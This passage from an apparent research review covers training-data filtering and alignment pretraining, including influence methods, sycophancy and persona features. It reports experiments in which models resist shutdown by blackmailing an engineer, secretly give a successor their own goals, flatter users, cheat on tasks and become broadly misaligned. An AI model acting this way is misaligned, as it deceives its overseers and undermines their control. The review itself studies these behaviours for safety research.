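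Strictly speaking, this filtering took place after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its training started from existing weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the security measures more fully. Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general text of an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

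Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test in which the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

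Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so most of the improvement came from something other than the material Moonshot took out. The effect still isn't trivial, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

At least three explanations are possible. General coding practice may teach most of what writing an exploit requires, since finding a flaw depends on understanding a program closely. Kimi K3 may already have learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and better reasoning would let the new model use them. Or the removal may have missed a lot of security material. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show what filtering the original pretraining data would have achieved. Training two smaller models from scratch, one with security text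 and one without, and then giving both the same coding practice would help to settle these questions.

### Finding text that a topic filter misses

A map might help researchers find influential text that doesn't look dangerous. Dai and colleagues give some reason to expect that such text exists, since they used influence scores to find indirect evidence for grammatical skills. Researchers could apply the same approach to a filtered model that still answers some dangerous questions, ranking the documents left in its training data by their influence on those answers.

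Facts are a harder case than grammar because influence scores have so far been poor at finding the text that teaches them. The map would also have to outperform making the existing classifier stricter, which takes much less work. Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering made even poor classifiers effective, though it weakened some other abilities, and that larger models came closer to losing only the unwanted subject. A fair test would compare removing the same number of additional tokens by influence, by the next-highest classifier scores, and at random. If removal by influence doesn't work better than removal by classifier score, there is no reason to compute influence for this purpose.

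Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM further weaken the case for a map, because they limit the damage from unlabelled text without identifying it. A developer who can accept some extra compute and a more complicated training run may not need to find the missed documents.

### Checking that the knowledge is gone

A map looks more useful after training, as a check. Behavioural tests can show that a model knows something, but failing to get the knowledge out doesn't prove that it isn't there. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attempts give only a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could recover. Being able to see whether the relevant components had formed would give independent evidence of whether the model has the knowledge.

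The models from *Deep Ignorance* are a good way to try this because O'Brien and colleagues have published them. The knowledge is present in the unfiltered model and largely absent from the filtered one. In the version with circuit breaking, it is mostly suppressed rather than removed, since further training brings it back quickly. A useful measurement of components should group the suppressed model with the unfiltered one, even though its answers are similar to the filtered model's. *Deep Ignorance* lists the internal difference between deep and shallow ignorance as an open question, and the researchers hope others will use the models to study it.

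Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of their filtered models. These classifiers could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model's activations, but they were noticeably worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to represent medical text as unfamiliar without having learned the distinctions between medical fields. Testing only whether the activations distinguish medical text from other text would therefore have wrongly suggested that the filtering had failed.

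There are practical obstacles too. The filtered and unfiltered models come from separate training runs, so researchers can't simply compare the same head in each, and nobody has identified a circuit for dangerous biology to look for. Measuring susceptibilities for attention heads alone already takes a lot of compute, and facts may depend more on MLP layers. The check is easier with GRAM because the modules have known locations. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module off raised the loss mainly on a small number of specialised words, and that turning it back up gradually restored the ability. But this check misses whatever has leaked into the shared weights.

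### Knowledge assembled from harmless text

Some dangerous abilities come from harmless text. A model that has learned ordinary chemistry, laboratory practice and careful reasoning may be able to work out a dangerous step that no document in its corpus describes. Even a perfectly accurate map could then be useless for filtering, because it would show small contributions from textbooks, research papers and many other documents, which a developer couldn't remove without losing abilities that people want. Roland and colleagues make the same point about their modules. If a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

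The same limit applies to information in the prompt, since nearly all of the corpus teaches a model to read. As models get access to search tools, gaps in what they remember will matter less. Rathi and Radford say that a very capable model might also learn a great deal from the few passages that slip past a filter. They still expect filtering to be useful, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason for much longer to reach an answer. If it writes that reasoning out, a monitor has far more text from which to detect what the user is asking for.

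## Shaping dispositions through training data

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as honesty or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Sycophancy has no vocabulary of its own, so text that teaches it is harder to find with a keyword list than text about virology. A model might pick up sycophancy from polite forum replies, sales copy or dialogue in novels, but an article criticising flattery would contain more of the obvious keywords than any of these.

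Dispositions also keep changing after pretraining. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Differences caused by pretraining text may shrink or reverse during these stages. Most experiments on dispositions change only the fine-tuning data, so their results may not hold for pretraining.

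### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AI

Many texts about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describe systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner suggested that a model trained on such text may come to behave as the text describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. These models are the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and were trained on about as much text. The researchers call the final phase of this training, which has more high-quality text, midtraining.

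The models differed in their training data about AI. One was trained on the ordinary mixture. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

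The test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The researchers generated their synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the developers want. The last column is for models that went through identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

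| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered data contained very little about AI systems facing such choices, while the added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

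The documents about misaligned AI helped or harmed the final model depending on when they were added to training. Added early, they raised the rate slightly before post-training, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on the ordinary mixture. The researchers think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added such documents only during midtraining or just after it, the rate rose to between 67% and 74%, and it was still about 42% after post-training. These late additions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

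### How far the result reaches

The researchers averaged over eight versions of each prompt, with the two answers in both orders, so a preference for option A can't explain the results. They trained only one model on each mixture, because a full run cost about $35,000. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance, but the six-point difference between the ordinary and filtered models after post-training could be.

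The effect extends to new scenarios in the held-out questions. However, these are still the same kind of question, written by the same language model, and the added documents were designed for this kind of choice. On a personality test, the documents about aligned AI lowered some scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the effect. The post-trained models also averaged two to four points lower on ordinary benchmarks than the model trained on the ordinary mixture.

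It is unclear how well the effect withstands further training. Tice and colleagues trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python conversations and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment stayed close to its post-training level. But a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, says such training moves models back toward the misalignment rates they had before post-training.

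The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training influences a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. It gives the example of Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like an AI from science fiction. A comparison by Tice and colleagues gives this some support. OLMo-2 7B, which was trained without special documents about AI, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time with the same instruction. However, its pretraining and post-training both differ from those of the four models, so the comparison can't show which caused the low rate.

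Claude 4 also provides evidence on the other side. In fictional test scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all the safety training was chat, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which fits this explanation but doesn't show which text was responsible.

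Both views can be right if pretraining matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. This would also explain why the effect lasted in Tice and colleagues' models, since their post-training safety data mostly covered misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

### Why "fiction" is too broad a label

Tice and colleagues also tried adding positive fiction about AI during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained a pretrained base model further on synthetic documents, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs,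 the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

The stories differed in ways that may matter. Anthropic's stories often explain why the character makes a decision, while Tice and colleagues note that theirs spend many tokens on plot and scenery. The models and tests also differed, and the blackmail scenario reads like the start of a dramatic story. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary. A row labelled "fiction" would combine stories with very different effects on the same disposition.

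None of these experiments identifies which part of the model is responsible for a change in behavior. Tice and colleagues provide good evidence that pretraining text about AI changes a model's choices, but they did not examine which heads, layers or features produce the change.

### Influence on a direction instead of an answer

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a convenient test for data attribution because the datasets are small enough that researchers can remove examples and retrain the model many times.

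An influence ranking for one particular answer can be misleading. An answer that recommends violent revenge may also mention privacy law, so the ranking can favour examples about law. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait. If v is the direction and a(x) is the activation vector on test text x, the strength of the trait is

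f_v(x) = v · a(x)

The influence of training example z on the trait is then

−∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the earlier influence formula with f_v as the measured quantity. H is again the curvature matrix. Kowal and colleagues write it without the minus sign, which reverses the order of the scores. Chen and colleagues made a similar substitution when they measured one attention head's output, but here the target is a direction to which many components may contribute.

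Two other methods use less compute and don't need the gradients. A vector filter measures how far the activations on a training answer point along v. Projection difference subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to that prompt. Suppose the training answer measures 5 and the model's own answer measures 4 for one prompt, while the figures for another prompt are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher because learning that answer requires a bigger change in the model.

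Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and math solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had another language model score its answers for "evil" or sycophancy.

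Concept Influence separated the examples better than standard influence functions for every dataset and both traits. Training Qwen on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make it considerably more evil than training it on all of them. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with the selected examples.

Part of the advantage may come from contrast, because researchers usually find a trait direction by subtracting activations on ordinary text from activations on text with the trait. Contrast also helped in some of Sindlinger and colleagues' tests. Standard influence functions might do better if they also compared good and bad answers.

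The table shows the time needed to score 1,000 examples. The last two figures leave out the slow step of estimating and inverting the curvature.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Standard influence function | 1,161 |

Concept Influence therefore takes about as long to run as the standard method. The vector filter is about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where the training text looks nothing like the behaviour being tested. The faster methods were most reliable when the training text resembled the tested behaviour.

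The vector filter did best on a more ordinary dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a score for conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the safest 5% gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. The result is useful, though both evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

All of these experiments concern fine-tuning. The trait directions came from existing models, so the rankings can't show which pretraining text created them.

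### Bad advice with unequal effects

Some harmful examples in a dataset contribute more than others to emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and did the same for cars and education. They calculated each example's influence on the difference between the model's aligned and misaligned answers. They then retrained the model on different selections of the examples, using 12 combinations of seed and data order for each selection.

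| Career advice used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | About 45% |
| Random 20% removed | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | Almost 55% |

Removing bad advice can therefore make a model worse. Differences also appeared throughout the ranking. The researchers split the ranked data into tenths and trained a model on each. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

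Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples also gave bad career advice less often, with the rate falling from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of the drop in wider misalignment may therefore have occurred because those examples teach bad advice less effectively.

The researchers repeated the test on ten Qwen and Llama models. In every model, removing the most influential examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential ones, but the influence rankings differed between models. For advice about cars, most rank correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Correlations between different seeds of the same model were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85. A ranking from one model was still useful for choosing examples for another, but usually less useful than the second model's own ranking.

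Paulo and colleagues then looked for a property that readers could use to recognise influential examples. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the relationship was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings had less effect than selecting them by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it also predicted influence poorly. A combination of properties might work better.

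### What this means for written rules

A hand-written filtering rule, such as "remove overconfident medical advice", has to target a property that people or classifiers can recognise. WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, almost perfectly separated good advice from bad when the researchers mixed them in equal amounts. Within the bad advice, removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. These results suggest that such rules can separate harmful text from harmless text well but are much worse at ranking the harmful examples.

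Developers still have reason to use broad rules. Even the least influential examples made models misaligned, and harmless versions of such datasets don't have a comparable effect. If developers can identify all the bad advice, removing all of it is simpler and safer than keeping the part with low influence scores. The filter has to be thorough, because a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment. The model in that test trained on nothing else, so the same number of examples might have less effect in a large mixture of harmless text.

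Influence scores are more useful when the harmful text doesn't fall into an obvious category, but developers would probably need to calculate them for their own model. This would take a lot of compute for a large pretraining corpus, and no one has shown that the rankings predict anything for pretraining.

A filter that checks only whether the assistant behaved well can also miss the part of an example that matters. In another fine-tuning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turns down an opportunity to do something unethical. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the transcripts also explained the assistant's ethical reasons.

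### When sycophancy appears

Researchers often blame sycophancy on post-training, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. They showed each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict presented as its own earlier answer, such as that putting peanuts in an allergic friend's cookies was wrong. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model judged the story again.

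The measure of sycophancy is how much more often the model changes its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of a change was 0.46 after a neutral remark and about 0.70 after disagreement, a difference of 0.24. The difference rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced text containing instructions. Post-training then changed it by about 0.15 or less, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in the Think version, which reasons at length before answering. Most of the sycophancy was therefore present before post-training began.

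The timing makes instruction-like text a plausible source, but Huang and Cai did not train a model without it, and other things changed at the same stage. Apertus 8B, a model from a Swiss project, also had instruction-like text in its pretraining data, yet it showed little sycophancy until supervised fine-tuning. Part of the rise in OLMo 3 may have a simpler explanation. A model that changes its verdict 46% of the time without any pressure is barely keeping track of the conversation, and midtraining may have taught it to follow what the user says. Repeating those 2,000 steps from the same checkpoint without the instruction text would test whether that text caused the rise.

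Which questions a finished model gives way on under pressure depended much less on pretraining than on post-training. Huang and Cai predicted where the model would give way from how earlier checkpoints responded to pressure, after accounting for verdicts that change without pressure. For OLMo 3 7B, using a pretraining checkpoint removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error. Using the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning removed 53% for the Instruct version and 89% for the Think version, and using the DPO checkpoints removed more than 90% for both.

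Tülu 3, a set of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama models, gave a similar result. For the 8-billion-parameter version, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error, compared with 19% for another assistant trained from the same base model. Two assistants can therefore inherit a similar overall level of sycophancy but be sycophantic on different questions. Changing the pretraining data might lower the average without fixing the cases that matter most to a developer.

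The study covers 240 moral stories and 240 factual claims, all in English and each with only two possible verdicts. Huang and Cai also found that a model's activations held some information about its later pattern that its answers did not, but they did not trace that information to a particular component.

### From text to component to disposition

One of the two links in this chain, from component to disposition, has good evidence. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent traits such as evil and sycophancy at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these to the finished assistant's activations still made it express the traits more strongly.

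The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. They may have formed even earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. As with attention heads, we can't identify a source from the timing alone.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closest to tracing the whole chain in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared SAE features in models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice, then strengthened or weakened individual features. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced its rate of misaligned answers to close to 1%. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the link from feature to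 behaviour is strong.

The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated these features. They found descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The pages also came from a public corpus, because the models' training data is private. A feature can respond strongly to text that had no part in forming it, just as induction heads respond to random tokens.

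Fine-tuning tests gave only partial support. Human-written documents that activated the features did not reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the researchers tidied them and added matching prompts. Synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did, at rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random. The subject matter therefore has some effect, but so does the form of the text. The failure of the human-written text is weak evidence about pretraining, because a model that already works as an assistant often becomes incoherent when trained on web pages.

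All four of Tice and colleagues' models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice, including the one trained on documents about aligned AI. This may be partly because some harmful personas come from human villains in ordinary fiction, and changing only the text about AI would leave them in place. More targeted documents may still help. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic on models that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks. Pretraining-style documents that separated such cheating from bad behaviour in general eliminated the broader misalignment.

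No study has yet changed the pretraining text and shown that a resulting change in a component of the model accounts for the change in behaviour. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and Vetter and colleagues changed features, and both groups then measured behaviour.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a first attempt would need no new pretraining. Researchers could look in each model's activations for a direction that separates aligned from misaligned choices by an AI, and measure how active it is on the test questions. They could then adjust that activity in the ordinary model to match the model trained on documents about aligned AI. If the ordinary model's misalignment rate fell from 45% towards 9%, and adjusting random directions didn't produce a similar drop, the added text would probably work largely through this direction.
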